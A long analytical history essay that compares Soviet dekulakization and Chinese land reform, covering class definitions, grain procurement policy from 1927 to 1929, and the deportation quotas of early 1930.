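# Violent class liquidation in Soviet dekulakization and Chinese land reform

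## Kulaks, landlords and the parties that ruled them

During dekulakization, which peaked from 1930 to 1933, the Soviet state confiscated the farms of peasants it called kulaks and deported about two million people to remote regions. In Chinese land reform, the Chinese Communist Party redistributed landlords' land between 1946 and 1953, beginning during its civil war against the Nationalist government and continuing after its victory in 1949. The violence of land reform killed between several hundred thousand and a few million people.

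Both ruling parties were Marxist-Leninist, and both said they were ending a class. From the end of 1929, the official Soviet phrase was "liquidation of the kulaks as a class", which meant that kulaks would cease to exist as a social group but did not by itself order the death of every member. Before they turned to removal, the Soviet government taxed kulaks heavily in 1927–1929 and the Chinese party spent years limiting rents, so both abandoned a working alternative.

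### Who held the land

Russia's great landowners were gone long before dekulakization began. In 1917 peasants seized the estates and divided them, and the Bolsheviks, the Marxist party that took power that November under Vladimir Lenin, abolished private ownership of land by decree. The land legally belonged to the state, but the village commune, an assembly of household heads, shared out the right to farm most of it. The American journalist William Henry Chamberlin, in *Soviet Russia*, described the peasants as thorough revolutionaries until they had split up the estates and as defenders of their own farms after that. After twelve years of Soviet pressure and persuasion, fewer than 5 per cent of peasants had tried collective farming.

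The division made villages much more equal. In Ukraine, according to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Kulak*, the share of peasants with less than one desiatin (about 1.1 hectares) fell from 32 to 10 per cent between 1917 and 1926. Over the same period, the share with two to eight sown desiatins rose from 39 to 70 per cent, and the share with more than eight fell from 16 to 8 per cent.

A peasant could therefore count as rich on very little. According to the same article, the households that officials classified as kulak in the late 1920s had property worth about 1,000 rubles, including the house, and an average income of 1,200 rubles a year, or 190 per family member. Even among the best-equipped farms, half hired nobody, and after expenses hired labour supplied only 1 or 2 per cent of a kulak family's net income. Most employers were poor: women on their own, the old, the very young, and farmers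 without a horse who paid a neighbour to plough. The article is openly hostile to the Soviet state, but its account of hiring draws on Soviet censuses. Peasants had reason to hide hired hands from census takers, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. *A New Czar*, a 1930 editorial in the American student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, similarly said that a kulak would be a "poor farmer" in the United States or Germany.

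Before 1949, land in China was private property that people could buy, sell and let to tenants. Liu Shaoqi, a Communist Party leader, said in June 1950 that landlords and rich peasants made up less than a tenth of the rural population and owned 70 to 80 per cent of the land. Later estimates put their share nearer half. Clans, temples and schools also held land, and Mao Zedong (1933), in *How to Differentiate the Classes in the Rural Areas*, observed that landlords and rich peasants controlled most of it.

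In at least some regions of China, landlords held far more land than poorer villagers. Jeffrey Javed's *Righteous Revolutionaries* (2022) reports that the average landlord in East China held over sixteen times as much land per head as a poor peasant and seven times as much as a middle peasant. The idea that the "rich" were barely richer than their neighbours therefore fits Soviet kulaks much better than Chinese landlords as a group, though it does fit many small landlords, some of whom lived on the rent of a few fields.

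### Sorting villagers by exploitation

Marxists classify people by how they make their living more than by how much they own. To them, a family exploits others when it lives on their labour by hiring workers for less than their work is worth, charging rent, or lending at interest. In the villages, Lenin's party saw labourers and poor peasants as allies, middle peasants as people who worked their own farms and might support either side, and kulaks as rural capitalists. The Chinese Communist Party added the category of landlords, who did no farm work.

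The doctrine was hard to turn into a rule that officials could apply to a household. "Kulak" means "fist" and had long been a village insult for moneylenders and traders. Soviet Union-wide law did not define the term until 1928, as the historian Galina Dobronozhenko pointed out in *"Kulak" as Object of Social Policy in 1928–1929* (2014). That year's tax rules defined it and instructed officials to find kulaks in about 3 per cent of households in each republic. Local officials found them in 1.6 per cent. The figure fell to 0.89 per cent after the finance authorities checked the lists and removed families that exploited nobody.

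On 21 May 1929 the government issued the test that historians usually quote. It set two income floors, 300 rubles a year per person and 1,500 per family. A household above both was a kulak farm if it also did any one of the following:

- hired labour;
- owned a machine with a motor, such as a mill or a churn;
- rented out equipment or buildings;
- traded;
- had income that did not come from work, a heading that covered priests.

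A hypothetical family of five that earned 1,600 rubles, or 320 a head, and owned a motorized mill would count as a kulak household. A family of the same size and income with no mill, hired hand or trade would not. Nor would a family of six with the mill and the same total income, because it would earn only 267 a head. The average household that officials actually classified as kulak earned 1,200 rubles, or 190 a head, which was below both of the test's income minimums. Few peasants earned enough to meet the test, and according to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine the government soon set it aside and let local authorities write their own. Dobronozhenko considers the decree less important in practice than the tax rules, which is probably right, since the decree's stated purpose was to determine which farms came under the Labour Code.

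The Chinese definitions date from 1933, when the party governed a small territory in the south called the Chinese Soviet Republic. *Collected Works of Mao Tse-tung 1917-1949 Volume 3* (1978), a US government translation, includes the version of June 1933. In that version, a landlord owns land "regardless of the amount", does no work or only incidental work, and lives by exploitation. A rich peasant works but also exploits others regularly, mostly by hiring labourers. A middle peasant lives wholly or mainly from his own labour. A poor peasant has to rent land and sell some of his labour, and a worker has little to sell except his labour.

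Two numerical lines made these categories usable. Foreign Languages Press' *The Agrarian Reform Law of the People's Republic of China* (1950) has both of them, in a set of 1933 rulings that the new national government reissued. Labour separated the landlord from the rich peasant. If one member of a family did essential farm work, such as ploughing, planting or reaping, for four months of the year, the family was ordinarily not a landlord family. Weeding, growing vegetables and minding the animals did not count as essential, and neither did managing the farm. Income separated the rich peasant from the middle peasant, by way of a fraction:

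exploitation share = income from exploitation ÷ (the family's own production + income from exploitation)

A family was classed as rich peasants if more than 15 per cent of its income was taken from others for three years running. In the worked example, a family produces goods worth 400 silver dollars and takes 100 from others, so its share is 100 ÷ 500, or 20 per cent, which makes it a rich peasant family. In August 1950 the Government Administration Council, China's cabinet, raised the threshold to 25 per cent in its decision on rural class status (1950). The same family would then be classed as middle peasants.

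Under the labour test, a former hired labourer could be classed as a landlord. The *Letter to Soviet Government of Huang-po District of Jui-chin County* (1933) records the findings of the territory's land department, which reviewed ten classifications from the district in July 1933. Chou Tsung-jen had worked as a hired labourer for twelve years. Two decades later his family of three owned 50 tan of land (a tan of land was a plot expected to yield one load of grain) and let all of it for 25 tan of rice a year. They also owned two strips of hill land and had lent out some money. The district had classed Chou as a middle peasant, but the land department ruled that he was a landlord, a "typical specimen", because nobody in the family worked and they lived on rent.

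The Foreign Languages Press volume gives the example of a household that had more land per head than Chou. It also had three members, and its land was rated at 60 piculs (a picul is the same unit as a tan). It farmed half the land, rented out the other half, lent money and hired out an ox. At the grain price used elsewhere in the rulings, it earned roughly 92 silver dollars from exploitation and 72 from its own fields. It was still a rich peasant household because one member did four months of essential labour.

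Under the policy of June 1933, the state confiscated everything a landlord had, while a rich peasant lost his land and any surplus animals, tools and buildings but received poorer land to work. The gap had widened by 1950, because the new law protected the land that rich peasants farmed themselves or with hired labour.

Some exceptions did take wealth into account. Someone who collected more than 100 piculs in rent and had a small family was classed as a landlord even if a family member worked, while someone who collected the same rent but had a large family and heavy expenses was classed as a rich peasant. A household that had rented out its land because its main worker had died or fallen ill kept its earlier status. These allowances were sensible, but party work teams and village meetings had to judge when each one applied. Javed adds that the labels did not fit well with the ties of kinship,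 religion and politics by which villagers knew one another, and that good personal relations between landlord and tenant often weakened any sense of class conflict.

### War Communism and the retreat of 1921

The Bolsheviks had already tried taking from the peasants by force during the civil war of 1918–1921, under an economy of state seizure and rationing that became known as War Communism. The cities and the Red Army needed food, but the currency was collapsing and the government had few goods to exchange for grain. In the summer of 1918 it sent armed detachments to collect grain and set up committees of poor peasants, who helped to find their neighbours' stocks and got part of the grain free or at a discount. From January 1919 the central government fixed the amount it needed and divided the total among provinces, districts and finally villages, largely without regard to what each farm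 could spare.

In August 1918 Lenin ordered party officials in the province of Penza to publicly hang at least a hundred known kulaks. In Ukraine, according to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine, the Bolsheviks took land, livestock and machines as well as grain. Soviet decrees banned leasing land and hiring labour, and officials began to use the word "dekulakization" for confiscation. In October 1920 a congress of Ukraine's poor-peasant committees resolved to eliminate kulak farms and drive their owners out of the villages. The authorities did not fully carry this out. They redistributed land but confiscated property only from farmers who had taken up arms. Soviet leaders nevertheless blamed kulaks for every rural revolt.

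Peasants gained nothing by sowing an extra field if the state took whatever they grew beyond their own needs, so many sowed less and hid what they could. Official Soviet statistics put the grain harvest at about 80 million tonnes in 1913, 45 million in 1920 and under 40 million in 1921. Requisition was only one cause of the decline, as seven years of war had taken men and horses from the farms and severe drought struck the Volga region in 1921. But grain collection had left villages without reserves, and the famine that followed killed perhaps five million people.

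By early 1921 peasants were in revolt in Tambov province and elsewhere, and in March the sailors at the Kronstadt naval base mutinied. That month Lenin persuaded the party's congress to replace requisition with a tax in kind, a set amount of produce that each household would know before it sowed. The government fixed the grain tax at 240 million poods (about 3.9 million tonnes), compared with a requisition target of 423 million the year before. Peasants could keep the rest and, within months, sell it on a legal private market. These changes began the New Economic Policy (NEP). From 1922 peasants could also lease land again, at first for six years and later for twelve, and the government gradually eased its limits on hiring. By 1926 the harvest was close to its pre-war level.

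Stalin and his colleagues had lived through all of this, so ignorance is a poor explanation for what they did in 1930. They knew that seizing produce cut the next harvest and that a moderate tax brought it back. However, they had not seen a full attempt to expropriate and expel every kulak, because the civil war campaign had mainly targeted grain. Some Bolsheviks also remembered requisition as the policy that had fed the Red Army and won the war.

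### Taxing, taking, removing, killing

Soviet dekulakization and Chinese land reform both used taxation, confiscation, removal from the community and killing against property owners, often in quick succession. Histories that describe the campaigns as "eliminating" a class tend not to distinguish between these measures.

Taxation leaves owners with a farm that can be taxed again the next year, as in 1921. Expropriation takes their property without compensation but need not physically harm them. The 1950 law in the Foreign Languages Press volume required officials to confiscate a landlord's land, draught animals, farm implements, surplus grain and surplus rural houses, and to give the landlord an equal share of land to work for a living.

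Removal goes further, and it can make taxes harder to collect. Mao (1927), in *Report on an investigation of the peasant movement in Hunan*, treated banishment and execution as separate punishments and wrote that peasants kept execution for the worst "local tyrants and evil gentry". He also reported a complaint from the province's finance officials that they were having trouble raising money because peasants were driving out the well-to-do. The Soviet government's decree of 1 February 1930 gave local authorities the power to confiscate all of a kulak's property and evict the owners from the region, according to the Presidential Library's *The mass collectivization began in the USSR*.

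The decision to kill landlords was separate from the decision to take their land. China's 1950 law set up tribunals to punish "hated despotic elements" guilty of "heinous crimes", and it banned indiscriminate arrest, beating and killing. As written, the law meant that a landlord who had committed no crime would lose land but would not be killed.

Each step from taxation to execution needs its own explanation. A grain shortage can explain a tax and perhaps a confiscation, but not why the state would use wagons, guards and food to send a family to Siberia after it had already lost its grain, animals and tools. A wish to break the influence of village notables might explain removing them but not executing them. In practice the steps could also overlap, since deportees who arrived in winter at a place without housing or food could die there without having been sentenced to death.

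## From taxing kulaks to liquidating them, 1927–1929

### The grain crisis

After the harvest of 1927, peasants sold the Soviet state much less grain than it had counted on. In *First Results of the Procurement Campaign and the Further Tasks of the Party*, the party's general secretary, Joseph Stalin (1928), put state purchases by January 1928 at barely 300 million poods (4.9 million tonnes), down from 428 million a year earlier. The government had planned to export 195 million poods that year to pay for industrial machinery but exported about 20 million, according to the historian Roberta Manning's (2001) *The Rise and Fall of "the Extraordinary Measures," January-June, 1928*.

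Low grain prices were a large part of the problem. Lynne Viola (2000), in *The Role of the OGPU in Dekulakization, Mass Deportations, and Special Resettlement*, explains that the state paid little for grain compared with what it charged for manufactured goods and what peasants could get for meat and butter. A peasant with spare grain was better off feeding it to his animals, selling it to a private trader or waiting for the price to rise, and the shops had little to buy anyway. Peasants were also eating more of their own grain than before. The weather made things worse. Manning found that crops failed in Ukraine and the North Caucasus, which normally supplied two-thirds of the grain on the market. Siberia and the Urals had record harvests but few mills, warehouses or railways.

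In 1927 Britain broke off diplomatic relations, and Soviet leaders warned that war might be close. People stocked up on goods, which emptied the shops further. In Viola's account, the war scare also turned an economic crisis into a political one, and officials came to see keeping grain for a better price as "hoarding" and selling it to a trader as "speculation".

Some local party organizations asked to raise the price of grain. On 29 December 1927 the Politburo, the party's top committee, called price rises "intolerable" and banned further discussion of them in the party or the press. It sent most of the available manufactured goods to the grain regions to give peasants something to buy. It also told officials to collect every tax, loan and insurance payment that peasants owed, to force them to sell grain.

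### Article 107

These steps brought in too little grain, and in January 1928 Stalin went to Siberia to take charge of collection there. A month earlier he had told a party congress that it was unrealistic to get rid of kulaks through the political police, the OGPU, and that the state should use economic policy and the law instead.

Stalin now used Article 107 of the Russian penal code, which punished speculation with prosecution and confiscation. Until then prosecutors had applied it to town dealers who built up large stocks. In his speeches on the trip, recorded in *Grain Procurements and the Prospects for the Development of Agriculture* (1928), he told officials to order kulaks to hand over their surplus at the state price and to prosecute those who refused. A peasant could therefore be treated as a speculator just for keeping grain he had grown. A quarter of the confiscated grain was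 to go to poorer peasants at low prices or on credit, which gave them a reason to help search their neighbours' farms. The committees of poor peasants had received a similar share in 1918.

Stalin claimed that individual kulak farms in Siberia held surpluses of 50,000 to 60,000 poods. His own later figures make this hard to believe. He put the entire kulak harvest of 1927 at a little over 600 million poods, and if kulaks made up about 4 per cent of the country's 25 million peasant households, the average kulak farm grew some 600 poods. Siberian farms were larger than most, but hardly the 80 to 100 times larger that his claim would require.

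When a Siberian banker, Zagumennyi, doubted that arrests would help, Stalin answered that they were meant to influence the middle peasants. He expected a middle peasant who saw two neighbours jailed for withholding grain to give up hoping for a better price and sell. Stalin was right in the short run. In Barnaul district, Manning reports, police arrested 54 "kulaks" and grain collection rose by 501 per cent at the end of January. Nationally, the state obtained twice as much grain in January as in December.

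By mid-June the OGPU had counted 18,279 arrests in the campaign, 6,211 of them of peasants who had withheld grain. Many of the people arrested were not kulaks even by the police's own classification, which in Ukraine listed only 452 of 1,017 as kulaks. A court in Kazakhskii district sentenced a farmer named Bondarenko to a year in prison and took his mill, threshing machine, cart, animals and 2,000 poods of wheat. When he asked what crime he had committed, the judge replied, "Our goal is to dekulakize you." The central government adopted that policy two years later.

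In February the Politburo tried to restrain local officials by limiting Article 107 to peasants with at least 2,000 poods (33 tonnes) in store. That was more than three times the average kulak harvest calculated above, so the limit would have spared most kulaks if officials had followed it, but arrests continued.

Peasants in Siberia were soon talking of sowing only for themselves. The 1928 harvest was about the same size as the 1927 harvest, but the state got 571 million poods of grain from it, down from 627 million. Bad crops in the south explain some of the drop, but the result still resembles what happened under War Communism.

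### From the tax bill to the auction

Alongside the arrests, the government overhauled the farm tax. According to Viola, the laws of 1928 and 1929 exempted the poorest farms, more than a third of the total, and taxed the stronger ones at steeply rising rates. The tax was harshest on kulaks, whose whole income officials estimated household by household, while most peasants paid standard rates for each hectare and animal. The state also restricted kulaks' access to credit and machinery and stripped many of the right to vote.

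The state wanted grain as well as tax money, and in March 1929 the Politburo approved what became known as the Ural-Siberian method, after the regions that had developed it. Hughes (1994), in *Capturing the Russian Peasantry*, treats it as the transition from the New Economic Policy to dekulakization. An official told the village how much grain it owed in total, and the village decided each household's share, assigning the most to those it called kulak. Every pood demanded of a rich farmer reduced what his neighbours had to supply, so the method could set villagers against each other, which was part of its purpose. It also let the government present its demand as the village's own decision.

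Article 61 of the penal code punished failure to meet obligations to the state. A decree at the end of June 1929 let village councils apply it themselves. For a first failure, they could fine a household up to five times the value of what it owed, and a second failure meant prison. A peasant who planned his refusal, or refused together with others, could go to prison and lose his property.

This could quickly ruin a farm. Suppose a household earned the average kulak income of 1,200 rubles a year and owned property worth 1,000 rubles, including the house.

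1. **Assessment.** The village sets its grain delivery at 250 poods.
2. **Default.** After keeping back seed, food and fodder, the family delivers 130. It is 120 poods short, which at an assumed state price of one ruble a pood comes to 120 rubles.
3. **Fine.** The council imposes the maximum, 5 × 120 = 600 rubles, or half a year's income.
4. **Confiscation.** The family cannot pay, so officials auction its goods. If these fetch half their value, raising 600 rubles takes 1,200 rubles' worth of property, and the family has only 1,000.

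A shortfall of 120 rubles has cost the family everything it owned, and it still owes 100 rubles. The auction prices here are a guess, but Hughes notes that in May 1929 prosecutors and OGPU men in the Siberian district of Biisk were worried about how cheaply such property was selling. Biisk had held 630 auctions by then.

Officially, the state was still collecting what peasants owed. But unlike under the tax of 1921, a household could not know in advance how much would be enough. When Siberia did well in January 1928, Stalin responded by raising its February target from 14 to 22 million poods.

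### Selling up to escape the label

A levy that rises steeply with visible wealth gives people a reason to have less of it. Many families sold animals and machines to pay their dues, or to drop out of the kulak category before the next assessment. Historians call this self-dekulakization. Viola gives official figures for what happened to the farms that the government was trying to tax:

| | 1927 | 1929 |
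|---|---|---|
| Kulak farms as a share of the peasant population, Russian Republic | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| The same, Ukraine | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Kulak farms' share of gross output, grain regions | 10.2% | 5.7% |

Kulaks cut the area they sowed by at least 40 per cent over the same two years. By the winter of 1929–1930 they had sold 60 to 70 per cent of their livestock in many places, and up to half of their machinery. Some of the recorded decline may reflect concealment, since families had good reason to hide what they owned. But the kulaks' share of output fell by almost half, which is too much for concealment alone to explain, and this left less to tax each year.

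The number of households taxed as kulaks, by contrast, rose. Dobronozhenko shows that officials taxed 220,000 households individually as kulaks in 1928–1929 (0.89 per cent of the total) and 706,600 in 1929–1930 (2.8 per cent). These figures and the earlier ones can both be right, because they count different things. The 1929 rules required officials to tax between 2 and 3 per cent of households this way, but at first set a minimum income of 500 rubles, part of which had to come from exploiting others. By July officials in Russia's main grain regions had found only 1.1 to 1.7 per cent of households to tax as kulaks. In September the finance commissariat secretly dropped the minimum and told officials to include any farm that showed a single sign of exploitation. As real kulak farms disappeared, officials met their target by taxing poorer ones.

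Prosecutors also began using Article 79 against peasants who slaughtered their animals and Article 169, which covered fraud, against those who sold property to avoid being classified as kulaks. Prosperous families could by then be imprisoned for disposing of their farms, even though keeping them could lead to ruin.

### Why the other plans lost

Two groups in the party had offered other ways to get the grain. Nikolai Bukharin, a Politburo member and the editor of Pravda, wanted to pay peasants enough to make them sell. He made this case in *Observations of an Economist* (1928), which the Central Committee condemned that November. The most detailed list of his proposals comes from an April speech by an opponent, Stalin (1929). According to Stalin, Bukharin would let grain prices rise, stop emergency measures and slow the building of collective farms. If grain still ran short, he would import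 about 50 million poods for 100 million rubles in foreign currency, and buy less machinery if there was not enough currency for both.

The plan had real costs, although Stalin had every reason to make it sound expensive. Higher grain prices meant either more expensive bread for workers or a subsidy to keep it cheap, and the imports would have covered only about 7 per cent of what the government thought the country needed in 1928. Stalin also made a moral argument in Siberia, where he said that kulaks were holding out for three times the official price and asked how the state could pay them that when poor peasants had already sold at the official price. This is a fair objection to raising prices suddenly in mid-season, but a much weaker one to announcing a higher price before the next harvest, when everyone could have benefited. The government raised its grain prices slightly in the summer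 of 1928, but private traders still paid much more.

The deeper disagreement was over who should pay for industry. Stalin accepted that peasants were paying "something in the nature of a tribute", since they received low prices for grain and paid high ones for factory goods. Bukharin called this the military-feudal exploitation of the peasantry. Shortages in the towns weakened Bukharin's position. Siegelbaum, in *Liquidation of the Kulaks as a Class*, writes that repeated shortfalls and workers' protests helped convince Stalin's group to stop relying mainly on the market to get food from the countryside.

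Bukharin and his allies had also helped prepare the repression they later opposed. Manning found that Bukharin publicly called for a stronger offensive against the kulak in October 1927, before Stalin did. Soon afterwards a draft decree circulated in the name of his ally Aleksei Rykov, the head of the government, which would have let the OGPU arrest private traders without a prosecutor's approval. Manning concludes that the two men turned against Stalin more because of the arrests that followed than because of his economic policies. By then they were losing the struggle for control of the party. According to an introduction to Communist International's *The C.P.S.U. November Plenum* (1929), Bukharin lost his post at the Communist International, the editorship of Pravda and his seat on the Politburo during 1929.

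The Left Opposition, led by Leon Trotsky, wanted to take more from richer peasants but leave them on their farms. Its economist Yevgeni Preobrazhensky had argued for years that the state should finance industry by buying grain cheaply and selling manufactured goods at high prices. In October 1927 the group proposed a compulsory grain loan of 150 to 200 million poods from the wealthiest tenth of households. That was more than enough to fill the gap in state supplies, and more than the 130 million poods that, by Stalin's count, kulaks sold outside the countryside in a year. The wealthiest tenth far outnumbered the kulaks, but collecting such a loan would probably have required searches and penalties as well.

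The party expelled Trotsky a few weeks later, and in January 1928 the police carried him out of his Moscow flat and into exile. The Left had lost the fight for power before anyone had seriously tried its policy. Within months, Stalin was taxing rich peasants more heavily and had claimed much of the Left's programme as his own. Heavy taxation of kulaks therefore got an imperfect trial in 1928–1929, because the state also used arrests and fines that would have driven farmers to sell up whatever the tax rate.

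### Who could join a collective farm

Stalin's own solution was to shift grain production to collective and state farms. In a May 1928 speech, excerpted in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Stalin on the Grain Crisis*, he pointed out that the harvest had recovered to its pre-war level but only half as much grain was reaching the market as before the war. He blamed small farms, where peasants ate most of what they grew. He had already told the Siberians that "so long as there are kulaks, so long will there be sabotage" of grain collection, and that collective and state farms should provide a third of the state's grain within three or four years.

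A kulak could pay tax and still work his own farm beside his neighbors', but if the whole village merged its fields, he would have to either join the merged farm or be left without a place in the village.

Party leaders argued for most of 1929 about whether to admit kulaks to collective farms. At a party conference in April, Mikhail Kalinin, the Soviet head of state, said it would be wrong to shut kulaks out forever, and the speakers after him divided evenly. The regions could not wait for a decision, because villages were already collectivizing. Viola describes how they set different policies. The Lower Volga admitted kulaks conditionally at the start of the year, and the Middle Volga was still doing so in midsummer. Siberia, the North Caucasus, the Central Black Earth region and Georgia refused to admit them.

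Moscow gave contradictory signals about whether collective farms should admit kulaks. In early July the agency in charge of collective farms and the Central Committee's rural department both supported conditional admission, the latter over the objections of most local officials at its own conference. Two weeks later the Central Committee endorsed the North Caucasus policy of keeping kulaks out and expelling those already in. In September officials denounced a collective farm called Krasnyi Meliorator as a front for kulaks. Viola describes the affair as a showcase that hardliners had manipulated, and it ended the debate. The Central Committee decided against admission in November, and a decree on the 15th ordered a purge of all collective farms.

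As late as December 1929, some senior officials were still looking for a middle way. A Politburo subcommittee put the kulak population at 5 or 6 million and judged it hopeless to exile them all. It proposed to keep most of them in the collective farms as workers without a vote, who could become full members after three to five years of good conduct. The plan was harsh, but although it would have taken the kulaks' property, it would have left most of them in their villages.

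### Expulsions before the order

By then several regions had begun removing people. The earliest case Viola found was in the Central Black Earth region, whose party committee decided in late June 1929 to exile groups of kulaks. Tatariia did the same in October. In November Ukraine's government ordered the removal of "socially dangerous elements" from its border areas, and in December Siberia, the North, Transcaucasia and the North Caucasus decided to expropriate or exile large numbers. Elsewhere officials moved kulaks to the worst land at the edge of the village.

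Local leaders had their own reasons to act. The OGPU recorded 12,763 incidents of rural unrest in 1929, from arson to mass disorders, up from 2,581 in 1928. Kulaks who expected to lose everything were selling or killing animals meant for the new collective farms. An official who seized a farm early could give its horses to the collective, and the threat of seizure helped push other peasants to join.

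Local officials went beyond their instructions, but in the direction Moscow was pushing them. The centre had set the grain targets, written the penalties and told officials that they could lose their jobs for leniency. In October the Politburo authorized the OGPU and the justice commissariat to deal quickly with kulaks who organized "terrorist acts", including by shooting them.

### Stalin's speech of 27 December 1929

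Stalin announced the new policy to a conference of Marxist scholars of agriculture. He spent most of the speech, which he published as *Concerning Questions of Agrarian Policy in the U.S.S.R.* (1929), attacking economic theories he associated with Bukharin's group, above all the idea that private and socialist farming could develop side by side. He said that agriculture had to become large-scale, and that it could do so only under capitalism or through collective farms.

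Near the end he turned to the kulaks. The party, he said, had "passed from the policy of restricting the exploiting tendencies of the kulaks" to eliminating them as a class. The past tense was accurate, since the fines, auctions and regional expulsions had been going on for months. Stalin defended the earlier policy as correct for its time. The state could not have attacked the kulaks in 1927, he argued, because it would have been left without their grain, and now it could replace them. He offered these figures, in millions of poods:

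| | Kulak farms, 1927 | Collective and state farms, 1927 | Collective and state farms, 1929 | Collective and state farms, 1930 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain grown | 600 | 80 | 400 | 900 |
| Grain sent to market | 130 | 35 | 130 | 400 |

Stalin's comparison of the new farms with the kulaks is weaker than it looks. In 1929 the new farms still grew 200 million poods less than the kulaks had in 1927, so Stalin was relying on a forecast for total output. Much of the increase also came from peasants who had brought their existing fields into a collective farm. Their grain was now counted as collective-farm output, but it did not add to the country's supply and so could not replace what the kulaks had grown. Stalin said that some collective farms in the Khoper area had sown 30 to 50 per cent more land by pooling tools, but he cited no other district.

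Even if the figures had been sound, they would have shown only that the state could manage without kulak farms, which was no reason to drive out the people who lived on them. Stalin's reason was political. He said Trotsky's side had wanted a policy of "pinpricks", whereas a real offensive meant hitting the kulaks so hard that they could not get up again. He called it ridiculous to ask whether to allow dekulakization where whole districts were collectivizing, because the poor and middle peasants were already carrying it out. "When the head is off," he said, "one does not mourn for the hair." He also ruled out letting kulaks join the collective farms, because they were "sworn enemies" of the movement.

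He did not mention deportation or execution, or say where the families should go. A party decree of 5 January 1930, excerpted in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Collectivization Drive Accelerated*, repeated his formula almost word for word. It gave the main grain regions until that autumn, or the following spring at the latest, to finish collectivization, but gave local officials no instructions on what to do with the kulaks.

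## Deportation quotas and the village brigades, 1930

By the time the Politburo issued instructions on what to do with the kulaks, on 30 January 1930, at least seven regional party committees had passed their own decrees and the OGPU had arrested about 90,000 people in the countryside. The instructions were much harsher than the plan the Politburo's own subcommittee had drawn up in December.

### Two plans for the kulaks

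The December subcommittee, under Karl Bauman, sorted kulaks by how they behaved. The state would arrest or exile those who actively resisted, and exile those who resisted less openly but would not accept the new order. The majority would stay in the collective farms without a vote. According to Viola, the members thought the kulaks had already lost much of their power and would soon disappear as an economic category. If so, there was little need to exile most of them.

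According to the party secretary of the Middle Volga, Bauman's group never settled on a final plan. On 15 January the Politburo appointed a new commission under Vyacheslav Molotov, one of Stalin's closest allies. Most of its members were regional party secretaries and OGPU officials, and they were more alarmed than Bauman's group had been. On 11 January Genrikh Yagoda, the deputy head of the OGPU, had written to his colleagues that there would be an insurrection unless the state took decisive measures before the spring sowing.

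The Politburo approved the new commission's draft on 30 January. A translation of the full text, Neodemocracy's *On measures to eliminate kulak farms in areas of complete collectivization* (2020), sets out three categories:

- **First category:** "counter-revolutionary kulak activists", who would go to concentration camps. The OGPU could execute organizers of terrorist acts and uprisings.
- **Second category:** the remaining activists, especially the richest kulaks, who would go into exile in remote areas.
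- **Third category:** all other kulaks, who would move to new plots in their own district, outside the collective farms.

Officials would confiscate tools, animals, buildings, fodder and seed from all three categories of kulaks. An exiled family could keep basic household goods, a few tools, some food and up to 500 rubles.

The two plans differed most over the third category. Under Bauman's plan, a kulak who caused no trouble could eventually become a full member of the collective farm. Molotov's plan offered him no prospect of joining, and he had to farm whatever land the authorities gave him, deliver produce to the state and perhaps work in a logging or road gang. The Politburo's stated aim was to break the kulaks' influence over poorer peasants and suppress any resistance. It also hoped to use their labour, and the decree mentioned timber and fishing as work for the exiles.

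The government kept the full decree secret and published only a short version on 1 February, so peasants could not read the rules officials were using to classify them. The Politburo reprimanded two regional committees for nearly publishing the rest of the decree.

### What the numbers counted

The Politburo told the OGPU to send about 60,000 "kulaks" to the camps and 150,000 "kulaks" to remote areas between February and May, at least half of them by 15 April. *Brutal Crime against Rural Life* (Daniel, 2020) makes clear that the 60,000 were individuals and the 150,000 were families. The decree's list of destinations supports this reading, because it assigned 70,000 families to the North, 50,000 to Siberia and 20,000 to 25,000 each to the Urals and Kazakhstan. OGPU planners assumed five people per family, so 150,000 families meant about 750,000 people. The families of camp prisoners were also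 supposed to be exiled, but the decree left unclear whether they counted towards the 150,000.

The decree divided the numbers among nine regions:

| Region | Camps or execution (persons) | Exile (families) |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 15,000 | 30,000–35,000 |
| Siberia | 5,000–6,000 | 25,000 |
| North Caucasus and Dagestan | 6,000–8,000 | 20,000 |
| Central Black Earth | 3,000–5,000 | 10,000–15,000 |
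| Urals | 4,000–5,000 | 10,000–15,000 |
| Kazakhstan | 5,000–6,000 | 10,000–15,000 |
| Lower Volga | 4,000–6,000 | 10,000–12,000 |
| Middle Volga | 3,000–4,000 | 8,000–10,000 |
| Belorussia | 4,000–5,000 | 6,000–7,000 |
| **Total** | **49,000–60,000** | **129,000–154,000** |

Other regions, including Moscow and Leningrad, would get their quotas later. Unlike the Chinese party later, the Politburo set no separate quota for executions. OGPU panels sentenced about 20,000 people to death in 1930, according to The Dmitriev Affair's *"Special" Settlements, 1930-1933*.

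Under a further guideline covering all three categories, officials in the main districts were to liquidate an average of 3 to 5 per cent of farms. The Politburo presented this as a way to protect middle peasants, but the range was above the government's own count of kulaks for 1929. By that count, a Ukrainian village of 200 households had about three kulak households, while the guideline implied liquidating six to ten. Only the lower end of the range was close to the share of households that officials had just taxed as kulaks.

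If officials had applied the guideline to all 25 million peasant households, they would have liquidated between 750,000 and 1.25 million. Most would have fallen into the third category. The Politburo set no number for this category, and the OGPU mostly left it to local government. Daniel notes that the OGPU had counted only 51,889 third-category families by August 1930.

### Who moved first

Some of the numbers in Moscow's regional quotas came from the regions themselves. On 8 January the North Caucasus party committee, with Moscow's agreement, decided to exile 20,000 families and divided that total among its counties. Three weeks later the Politburo gave the region a quota of exactly 20,000. When the OGPU asked the Northern region whether it could take 100,000 families, its officials offered to take 50,000 to 70,000, and the Politburo set the figure at 70,000. The OGPU chief in the Urals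 planned to exile 5,000 local families and asked permission to raise the number to 15,000, and his region's quota was 10,000 to 15,000. Many regional leaders sat on Molotov's commission, which helps explain why the quotas matched the regions' figures.

The OGPU began planning before the commission had met. On 18 January Yagoda and his colleague Yefim Evdokimov telegraphed their representatives in six regions. The representatives had to report how many kulaks they intended to exile and from which districts, choose railway stations where the exiles would assemble, and count the police and troops available. They also had to finish open investigations quickly to free prison space. In a second telegram on the 23rd, the OGPU asked how many railway wagons they needed and what the operation would cost. In Viola's view, the Politburo grafted its decree onto this OGPU plan, which the police had modelled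 on what the regions were already doing.

The police were struggling to keep up with local officials. On 24 January Yagoda complained that authorities near Moscow had dekulakized 520 kulaks in a single district without notifying the OGPU. The next day his deputies warned eight regions about "spontaneous" expulsions. The OGPU also moved early. In the Urals it began mass arrests on 27 January and had reported 4,685 by the 29th, already within the quota that the Politburo approved a day later.

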